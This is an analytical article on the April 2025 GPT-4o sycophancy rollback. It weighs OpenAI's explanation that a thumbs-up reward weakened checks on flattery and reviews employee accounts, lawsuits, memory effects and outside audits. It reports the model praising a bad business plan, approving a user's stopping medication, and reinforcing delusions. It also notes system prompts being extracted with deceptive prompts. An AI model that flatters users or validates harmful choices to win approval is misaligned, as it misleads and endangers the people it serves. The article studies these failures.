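# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as evidence about user-feedback rewards

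## What happened to ChatGPT in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within five days. The new version flattered people, agreed with them and encouraged plans it should have warned against. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI said this happened because it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened an older reward that had limited sycophancy.

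The explanation fits an old worry. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that in 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described a type of model, the "sycophant", that tells users what they want to hear. If training rewards approval, a model may learn to win approval at the expense of being useful. That would be a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. Establishing whether the April update was such a case is harder than it may seem.

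### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two public accounts. OpenAI expected a small change, and in its release notes for 25 April it mentioned memory, problem-solving in technical subjects and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Some in-house testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a trial had liked it, and OpenAI released it.

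Complaints spread on X and Reddit over the weekend. On the night of Sunday 27 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (post reproduced in VentureBeat, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one included the line "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had written that the launch prompt "had unintended behavior effects", so for a day or two the prompt seemed to be the cause. According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes was not the cause and that the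 new prompt was a stopgap.

Replacing the model itself took longer. The rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon, Altman announced that free users were all back on the earlier version and that paying users should follow later that day (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, Fortune). OpenAI also published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In it, OpenAI called the withdrawn update "overly flattering or agreeable" and put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. That figure is an upper limit on how many people used the faulty version, since not all of them will have opened ChatGPT in those few days or used GPT-4o when they did. OpenAI published its fuller account on Friday 2 May.

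Reports differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says it was one from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI withdrew a version known internally as HH and restored one from late March known as GG. They drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The release notes fit the newspaper's account better, because the last GPT-4o update they list before April's is dated 27 March, and on 29 April OpenAI wrote only that it had "reverted the most recent update". GG was among the versions that Altman had called sycophantic, so the rollback undid the April update but left any earlier sycophancy in place.

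### What users saw

The public record of HH's behaviour consists mostly of screenshots. One Reddit user pitched ChatGPT a business selling "shit on a stick". In a reply that Willison (2025) quoted at length, ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". According to the title of the user's post, ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into it.

CNN (2025) reported that ChatGPT told a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on this case when the BBC asked (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). An X account that often criticizes AI sent ChatGPT a message from an imagined person who had stopped their medication and left their family, believing that the family was behind radio signals coming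 through the walls. In the account's screenshot, ChatGPT first thanked the user for their trust and then said "good for you". VentureBeat dated that post to 28 April, after the first change to the system prompt.

An editor at The Verge who entered the same text got a more measured reply, according to a copy of the magazine's report on techyes. This does not discredit the screenshot, because chat models pick their words partly at random and the system prompt changed during the episode. But people post the replies that shock or amuse them, so screenshots cannot show how often the model behaved this way. An observation from routine use may be more useful here. A reporter for Fortune (2025) who asked for feedback on an outline during ordinary work noticed the responses becoming more effusive, with phrases such as "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer".

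OpenAI acknowledged the behaviour on 2 May, writing that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". It did not say in either post how often this happened.

### How ratings become training

A language model first learns to continue any passage of text by training on a very large body of writing. Post-training, which OpenAI described as having two stages, then turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people and by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to prompts, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

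Such a score is a reward signal. People cannot rate every response in a large training run, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, on a sample of human judgements and use it to predict the rest. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The weighted combination of these signals is a composite reward.

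The weights given to different reward signals can by themselves decide which reply scores higher. In an invented example, a user submits a weak business plan and the model tries two replies. The candid reply scores 0.8 on a signal for quality and 0.4 on a signal for what users like, while the gushing reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality carries four fifths of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the gushing reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

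The signal that OpenAI added in April came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users can give responses. Each rating applies to a single response, but OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Paid annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, often one that somebody else wrote, and pick the better one under written guidelines. Their choice isolates the difference between the two answers. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer with nothing to compare it to. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on praise for their own novel has a personal stake in the verdict and has not seen the honest review they might have received instead.

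Few users give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns over nine weeks, or 0.6%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cautions that users who rate conversations are a self-selected group, and that the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary ones. About three quarters of Claude users' ratings in October and November 2024 were positive.

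Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still carry useful information. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), crowdworkers judged messages from a public chatbot that users had already rated. They called the liked messages "good" more often than other messages, and the disliked ones much less often. OpenAI likewise said of its own data that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If the ratings cause a problem, it is in the minority of cases where what pleases a user differs from what helps them, and an average over all messages hides those cases.

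### Agreement, praise and validation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited it in April 2025. In a passage that Nolan quoted, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "erodes trust" and that a model asked for a critique should give constructive feedback rather than act like "a sponge that doles out praise".

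Beyond that core, the definition of sycophancy is less clear. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. For the April episode, it helps to distinguish three behaviours.

Factual agreement is the simplest kind of sycophancy to measure. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model is being sycophantic if it answers 6 when asked neutrally but 5 when this user asks.

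Praise evaluates the user or the user's work, and whether it is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a five-year-old and an engineer who each solve a simple sum. "Great job" suits the child but is odd for the engineer.

Emotional validation means endorsing someone's feelings or reassuring them without judging anyone's ability, as in "I understand why you feel that way". Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, gave eight models about 3,000 requests for personal advice and found validation in 76% of the models' answers, compared with 22% of people's answers. It is debatable how much of that gap is a fault. *FIGS* (2026) objects that a later version of this measure flags any acknowledgement of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. *When Helpfulness Becomes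 Sycophancy* (2026) would reserve the label "sycophancy" for cases where support for the user costs accuracy or sound judgement. The medication reply's warmth was harmless, but the reply still fails this stricter test because it approved of stopping treatment.

The three behaviours can also change independently. In 2025 experiments, Vennemeyer and colleagues found directions in the internal activations of several open models that corresponded to sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Pushing a model along one direction made the matching behaviour more or less frequent and barely changed the others. They did not test GPT-4o, but the result suggests that evidence about one kind of sycophancy may not apply to the others. The replies that made HH notorious were mostly praise and validation, while research has concentrated on the kind of sycophancy that is easiest to score. Of the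 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with factual or logical errors, 12 covered explicit praise and 11 covered explicit emotional validation.

How often a model flatters users also depends on the subject. In 2026 tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. A test set made of school problems could therefore miss nearly all of a model's flattery.

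### Four questions about the cause

OpenAI's explanation combines claims that need different kinds of evidence. The most basic claim is that users' ratings favour agreement. If users rated candid and flattering answers equally, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not push a model to flatter. Studies of human preferences are relevant here, though paid raters may not share the bias of people who rate answers in ChatGPT.

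Even a strong bias in the ratings would show only that rewarding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have caused HH's behaviour, not that it did. Only OpenAI has the means to run the direct test, an ablation, which would retrain HH without the thumbs signal, leave everything else unchanged and compare the results.

The sycophancy could have come from a bias in the new signal, the weakening of an older signal that had kept flattery in check, or another part of the update. In the business plan example, the first two causes both contributed, because the gushing reply won when weight moved from quality to what users like. These causes need not occur together. Even a new signal that didn't reward flattery could dilute the older one and let through a bias from elsewhere in training. The April update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI thought that each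 of these changes might have played a part. The remedy depends on the cause, since fixing a biased signal means correcting or removing it, while a diluted signal only needs its weight restored.

This case alone does not establish a general claim about optimizing for user approval. It is one update by one company, which made several changes at once, and no published comparison separates their effects. Supporting a general claim would also require a theory of when approval and benefit to users diverge, and experiments that change only the reward.

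## OpenAI's published explanation of the cause

OpenAI explained HH's sycophancy twice, on 29 April and 2 May 2025. It first gave a single cause in a short paragraph. In the second post, it named several causes, sketched how they might have worked together and qualified most of what it said. Outsiders have had little other information about the cause, so the wording of both posts matters.

### From one cause to several

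On 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had been trying to improve the model's default personality but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. "As a result", GPT-4o had moved towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI stated this cause without qualification, but did not say how it had used the feedback it focused on too much. Feedback can act as a reward during training, and it can also guide the decision to release a finished model that trial users have rated. OpenAI used feedback in both ways in April, so its explanation could refer to either.

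In the same post, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as one of the "user signals" it ordinarily uses to teach models how to apply the Model Spec. Three days later, OpenAI wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs feedback. Some readers concluded that OpenAI had never used the ratings this way before. This surprised Willison (2025), because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, drew the same conclusion in a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

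The two posts are compatible. "Additional" need not mean "first", and OpenAI described the change as an attempt to "better incorporate user feedback", which suggests some earlier use. An August 2024 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* already mentions "new research methods based on user feedback". OpenAI may have used thumbs ratings to choose training examples or compare finished models, then turned them into a direct reward in April, or it may already have had a thumbs reward and added another. OpenAI did not say which in either post. If earlier versions of GPT-4o were trained on a thumbs reward without comparable trouble, the presence of such a reward cannot by itself explain HH, and the cause would have to be the reward's weight or design.

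OpenAI did not mention the new reward in its release notes for 25 April, so the public record from before the complaints does not help explain the cause. On 2 May, OpenAI conceded that those notes contained too little information.

Fortune reported that Altman had complained about more than one update, which further complicates OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI says it introduced the additional reward with HH. If GG was already too sycophantic, part of the problem predates that reward, and the signal that had supposedly kept sycophancy in check had only partly done so. OpenAI's wording on 2 May is consistent with this, since it called HH "noticeably more sycophantic" rather than newly sycophantic.

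### The separate claims

In its 2 May explanation, OpenAI made at least eight claims, some more confidently than others. The last column of this table lists evidence that would test each one.

| Claim | OpenAI's qualification | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs feedback | None | Training records |
| Each change looked beneficial on its own | None | Results of the separate tests |
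| Each change contributed to sycophancy once combined | "early assessment", "may have played a part" | Sycophancy scores with and without each change |
| Together, the changes weakened the primary reward signal's influence | "we believe" | Weights and typical scores of every signal, before and after |
| The primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check | None of its own | That signal's scores for candid and flattering answers |
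| User feedback favours agreeable responses | "can sometimes" | Thumbs ratings of candid and flattering answers to the same prompts |
| That bias amplified the shift | "likely" | Retraining without the thumbs reward |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | "in some cases", with no evidence of a broad effect | The same model with memory on and off |

OpenAI mostly stated what it had done without qualification, but qualified its explanation of why the model changed. The exception is its claim that the primary reward signal "had been holding sycophancy in check", which it mentioned in passing as if it were established. OpenAI gave no evidence for this claim, though the idea that a safeguard was weakened depends on it.

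A weakened safeguard also cannot explain the change alone, because something else in training must have favoured flattery. OpenAI suggested user feedback, but wrote that this feedback was "likely amplifying the shift we saw", which implies that the shift already existed. OpenAI did not say what started it. The bias may have come from earlier rounds of training, which would fit Altman's complaint.

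It is also hard to see how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward signal, whereas a new reward competes directly with the old ones for influence over training. Memory more plausibly has the effect Mowshowitz predicted, making sycophancy more effective because the model knows which answers a particular user would find flattering. That could happen with the primary signal at full strength. OpenAI's statement that "these changes" together weakened the signal therefore fits the thumbs reward better than memory or fresher data, unless OpenAI also altered its rewards when it changed memory, which it did not mention.

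Retellings have tended to drop OpenAI's qualifications. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training models with human feedback, says the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal "overpowered the primary rewards". It offers the intuition that reinforcement learning will always optimize whichever objective is easiest to move. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials of US government agencies, says OpenAI applied "heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics". Either account may be right, but OpenAI published no weights. It claimed only that the primary signal had lost influence, which could be true even if that signal was still the strongest.

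### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not describe the primary reward signal, which could be a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, a score for following the Model Spec or something else. OpenAI also did not explain how it converted thumbs ratings into a reward. If it trained a reward model on them, that model could have exaggerated or softened whatever bias the ratings contained. OpenAI did not publish sycophancy scores for HH or GG, or any ablation.

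OpenAI could probably have tested whether any one of April's training changes was enough to cause the sycophancy. It wrote that an update often combines many small changes that it has first tested independently, and that April's changes had looked good individually. So it probably had, or could recreate, versions of GPT-4o with only one of the changes, and it could have scored those versions for sycophancy.

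That would not have settled OpenAI's claim, which was about the changes in combination. Three changes that are harmless separately can still do damage together. A complete test of three changes takes eight models: one with none of them, three with one, three with two, and one with all three. OpenAI said there were other changes too, and each of those would double the number of models. Starting from the full update and removing one change at a time would need fewer models.

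Mowshowitz quoted the AI writer John Pressman, who complained that OpenAI had given too little detail for anyone to judge how serious the failure was. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had disclosed enough to condemn the release decision, but agreed that much less was known about how the sycophancy got into the model. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had still not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification of them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats accounts like OpenAI's as consistent with the theory that training on human preferences encourages agreement. But it objects that they leave a "core mechanistic gap" because they do not show when a reward model picks up the bias, or when optimizing against a fixed reward makes the bias worse.

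### The goblin investigation

On 29 April 2026, a year after its first post on sycophancy, OpenAI published a fuller investigation of a different behaviour. Its models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward the company had designed for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select.

The investigators first counted words and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. They later found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. By those figures, goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others. Nerdy's instructions, which called for "playful use of language", explained part of the difference.

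OpenAI next compared the rewards for responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning, setting those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" against other responses to the same task. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Because the responses answered the same task, a difference in subject matter could not explain the gap.

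Goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, where the Nerdy reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy setting to ordinary conversations. It also found many creature words in the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5, a later model. OpenAI explained the spread as a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in the model's responses, some of those responses become training examples, and the next round of training strengthens the habit.

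OpenAI could have run the same kind of audit on HH. It would have needed no retraining, only pairs of saved responses to the same prompt, one candid and one flattering, and the score each reward signal gave them. If the thumbs reward consistently scored the flattering response higher and the primary signal consistently scored the candid one higher, that would have directly supported the two central claims of 2 May. OpenAI could then have tracked the rate of flattery through training to see whether it rose as the model learned from the new reward.

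The comparison is a little unfair to the 2025 posts, because mentions of goblins are easy to count, while deciding whether praise is excessive takes judgment. OpenAI also published its longer sycophancy post about a week after HH's release, whereas the goblin inquiry ran for months and produced auditing tools that the company may not have had a year earlier. Both accounts followed public embarrassment. Shortly before the goblin account, Wired had reported that OpenAI's coding tool Codex carried an instruction never to talk about goblins unless they were clearly relevant, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

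In the goblin case, OpenAI measured a link between one reward and one habit, but it also published no ablation. It reported how often the reward's preference appeared, but not how large the preference was. The fall in goblin mentions it reported for GPT-5.4 came from retiring the Nerdy personality, not from retraining a model without the reward. OpenAI did remove the reward and filter the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and its goblin mentions rose again even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

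### What OpenAI said later

After the first post, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, answered questions on Reddit. According to Georgetown Law, she said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. Her explanation is consistent with both posts but adds little to them.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, came closer to describing a mechanism in the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), released on 1 July. Chen described training as a complicated mix of reward models, in which a thumbs-up teaches the model to respond in ways that earn more of them. Such a reward, "if balanced incorrectly, can lead to the model being more sycophantic". Chen used the present tense two months after the rollback, which may mean OpenAI was still rewarding thumbs-ups, but Chen may only have been simplifying for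 a general audience.

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback" since the rollback, but it did not describe the change. It also said that it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, and that it tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that those who returned found ChatGPT useful.

Measuring return visits follows OpenAI's promise of 29 April to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It should catch some failures that thumbs ratings miss, such as advice that sounds good but turns out badly within a week. But people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so return visits are still a proxy for approval, though a slower one than thumbs ratings.

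Three days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report, described a different remedy in more detail. The company scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and made that score a separate reward signal. On a fixed set of test prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its direct successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

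These results show that OpenAI could measure and reduce sycophancy. They are weak evidence about what caused it in April, because penalizing sycophancy directly should reduce it regardless of the cause. The comparison also used that summer's version of GPT-4o, so HH still has no published score.

OpenAI continued to use people's reactions. The part of GPT-5 that decides which model should answer a question learns partly from users' preferences between responses. OpenAI later made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people had found it too formal, and its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice copied into *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in the *Nick Turley* episode of Lenny's Podcast that OpenAI now measured sycophancy with every release. So user feedback still shaped the model's personality,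 but OpenAI measured sycophancy separately to limit the damage. OpenAI did not confirm or revise its "early assessment" of 2 May in any of these statements.

### How far to trust the account

The best reason to believe OpenAI is that only it could see the rewards, the training records and the ratings. It also disclosed that it had put users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into the reward, had no sycophancy test among its release checks, and had released the model despite some testers' doubts. A company looking only for a flattering story would have left these facts out, and the RLHF Book lecturer called the post "unusually candid". There is little reason to doubt that the thumbs reward existed.

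The disclosures are weaker evidence for the diagnosis. By 2 May the sycophancy was public knowledge, and OpenAI had to explain it. Blaming a recent change that upset a good balance was convenient, because the company could reverse the change and leave its older models and general methods alone. On Lenny's Podcast, Turley called such behaviour "a bug" and argued that OpenAI's business model gave it no incentive to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT. That may be so, but OpenAI does benefit when people like ChatGPT enough to return and subscribe, and it had released HH because trial users liked it.

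People inside a company can also misread their own system when they have only days to investigate. McLaughlin first pointed to the system prompt. OpenAI then blamed short-term feedback in its 29 April post and a combination of changes in its 2 May post. These shifting explanations look more like an investigation in progress than deception, but they are a reason to take the words "early assessment" literally.

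The sharpest disagreement is over whether the fault lay in the balance of rewards or in rewarding user approval at all. OpenAI has consistently described a problem of balance. Lowe thought that using thumbs-up data in any form was risky. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that a training signal should never come from users, because a model that optimizes it will learn to manipulate them. Mowshowitz, who quoted both in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, observed that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. To decide between these views, OpenAI would have to train several models that differ only in the weight of the thumbs reward, including one with a weight of zero, and see whether sycophancy disappears at a modest weight or only at zero.

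## Employee accounts and outside tests of the deployed model

OpenAI has published no such experiment, and nobody outside the company can run it. The remaining evidence about the cause comes from employees who spoke to reporters, two leaked system prompts, and people who tested ChatGPT without access to its training.

### What employees told the New York Times

On 28 April 2025, the teams that work on ChatGPT held an emergency meeting at OpenAI's San Francisco offices. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they examined what had gone into HH and traced the problem to its training, in which they "had weighted too heavily the ChatGPT exchanges that users liked".

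This account is simpler and firmer than the explanation OpenAI published on 2 May. It leaves out memory, fresher data and the primary reward signal, and it blames a weight that was too high, which OpenAI implied but never stated. OpenAI had half a year to check its "early assessment" before the article appeared, so the firmer wording may reflect later work. The reporters may also have just condensed the explanation for a newspaper story. They say how many employees support several of the article's other claims, but they give no number for this one. They also do not say whether the teams retrained anything or only read through the recipe.

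The article is not independent confirmation either. The teams that examined HH presumably supplied the findings for OpenAI's post, so the two accounts probably agree because they describe the same investigation. The interviews make it less likely that the post was a cover story. Some employees spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs, and the article contains unflattering details about the decision to release HH. If many of them had blamed something other than user feedback, the article would have been a natural place to say so.

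According to the newspaper, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and chose HH after trial users preferred it. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered, and users liked flattery, this choice would have favoured a flattering version even if the thumbs reward had no effect. Retraining HH without the thumbs reward would not test whether the choice between candidates had made it more flattering.

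On 29 April, OpenAI described GG as "more balanced", although Altman's complaint had also applied to GG. Both can be true, because GG could be better than HH and still flatter too much. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI settled for GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

Signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the newspaper that the emails had drawn attention to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". GG did not come out until 27 March, so some of the emails were probably about an earlier version. The emails are a poor measure of how common the behaviour was, because people who had ordinary conversations with ChatGPT had no reason to write to Altman.

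### Lawsuits

Court cases could eventually make training records or sworn testimony public. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, but none of the litigation appears to have revealed any evidence about how OpenAI trained HH. The reported allegations mostly concern what ChatGPT told people.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of ChatGPT by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), cites their case as alleging that OpenAI inadequately tested GPT-5 for the behaviours that could lead to such tragedies. This allegation does not concern rewards. In April 2026, an anonymous woman alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged her former partner's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's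 Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, is suing because, he says, ChatGPT convinced him over three weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough.

The dates in two of these cases bear on the cause, though the legal claims do not. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, weeks before OpenAI released HH. Brooks's delusion began on 6 May (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*), a week after OpenAI withdrew HH. If the allegations about ChatGPT's behavior are accurate, other versions of GPT-4o produced much of it.

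### The system prompt

For the first few days, outsiders could read only one part of the update, the system prompt. Willison compared copies from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who had used deceptive prompts to extract them from ChatGPT.

The old passage told the model to match the user's vibe, "adapt to the user's tone and preference" and show "genuine curiosity". The replacement began "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and told the model to be direct and to show "professionalism and grounded honesty".

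The old passage contained no instruction to praise users or agree with them. A model can match someone's tone while telling them that their plan is bad. The instruction to adapt to a user's "preference" is vaguer and could have made a model that already tended to flatter users do so more. But Willison noted reports that the line about vibes had been in the prompt for much longer than HH had been in use. If so, earlier versions of GPT-4o had the same line and drew fewer complaints, so the line cannot by itself explain why HH drew more.

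The prompt could still have contributed. An instruction to adapt to the user might have a much larger effect on a model that training had already made more sycophantic, which would fit McLaughlin's remark about "unintended behavior effects". The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that also reproduced the two texts, doubted that the prompt explained the episode. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the cause lay in the model's training.

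Measuring the effect of the prompt change might have settled whether the old prompt caused the flattery. Users had HH with the new instructions from late Sunday until the rollback reached them. OpenAI said it had changed the prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but did not report how much flattery remained. A large drop would not have shown that the old prompt was the cause, because telling a model not to flatter should reduce flattery whatever its cause. Persistent flattery would have been more informative, since it would have shown that the problem did not depend on the old wording.

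### Memory

ChatGPT's memory feature can carry information from earlier conversations into new ones. It could contribute to sycophancy during use by giving the model details about what a particular user wants to hear. Alternatively, a company could have trained its model differently because of the feature.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, described the second possibility in posts on X. When his team first built memory, it planned to let people see and edit the system's profile of them. People reacted badly to entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback]," Parakhin wrote.

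The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* presents Parakhin's post as the history of ChatGPT. Willison (2025), quoting the same post, labels it "talking about Bing", Microsoft's search engine, whose chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology. Parakhin had led Bing, so "we" most likely means Microsoft. The words "this batch" may refer to the ChatGPT of April 2025, but then Parakhin was commenting on another company's training from outside. The post also describes deliberate flattery, whereas OpenAI called HH's behaviour unintended. At most, it shows that people at a closely related company had seen users react badly to candour and thought training had changed in response. In that account, too, users' reactions are the underlying cause, and memory only triggered them.

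Parakhin added that turning memory off does not change a model that has learned to flatter. If remembered details produce the flattery, it should fade when memory is off, but much of it should remain if training produced it. Kirgis and colleagues came close to checking this in the autumn of 2025. They used temporary chats in ChatGPT so that one conversation could not influence the next, and GPT-4o still praised the user heavily. That version therefore did not need earlier conversations to flatter. Nobody has reported the same check on HH.

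A later experiment roughly supports OpenAI's narrow claim that memory worsens sycophancy in some cases. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people talked to a chatbot for two weeks, each making about 90 queries. The researchers then compared five language models with and without that history. The models tended to agree with the user more when they had the history, and the increase was largest when a model condensed information about the user into a profile.

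Some of that effect may come from the length of the context rather than from information about the user. The MIT researchers found that unrelated text from synthetic conversations also made some models more agreeable. Models became more likely to echo users' political views only when the history revealed something about those views.

These results make it plausible that memory amplifies flattery. They are much weaker evidence about whether memory caused the change in April, because OpenAI never described what the update did to memory. A better memory might have stored more about each user or retrieved it more often, and each would affect flattery differently.

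### Tests of later versions

HH was in general use for about four days, and nobody appears to have published a controlled test of it, though outsiders have tested several other versions.

After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It answered that there might be metaphorical senses to explore, but that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". The restored version, presumably GG, passed that test, but a single reply to a blunt question cannot show how it behaved in general, and the reporter had no reply from HH to compare it with.

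Adler, a professional tester who had led OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), published on 8 May, that the lack of a sycophancy test was only part of the problem. It was also unclear what such a test would have shown, and whether the restored ChatGPT was any better.

In October, Adler published an analysis of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, which ran to about a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had found a formula with limitless potential. Adler used classifiers developed by OpenAI, which automatically label messages for particular behaviours. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that the sample was 200 messages. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages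 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special.

The percentages describe one conversation, which Adler chose because it had gone badly wrong, so they don't measure how often GPT-4o behaved this way. They do show that GPT-4o was still capable of sustained, extreme agreement after the rollback, since the conversation began on 6 May, when the model was GG or a successor.

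The audit by Kirgis and colleagues is the most careful outside test of GPT-4o in this group, though it came much later. The researchers wrote 14 opening messages about topics such as weather control, vaccine conspiracies and signs hidden in everyday noise. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. They ran each conversation with GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the ChatGPT website and once through the API, the channel that programmers use, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. A reply could contain several instances, so average scores per turn can exceed 3.

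| Average score per turn | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

On the ChatGPT website, after accounting for strength, GPT-4o was about twice as sycophantic as GPT-5 and more than three times as likely to reinforce a delusion. The two graders often disagreed about individual replies, and their turn-by-turn sycophancy scores had a correlation of only 0.21. GPT-4o did worse overall whichever grader the researchers used, so that finding is more trustworthy than any single figure in the table.

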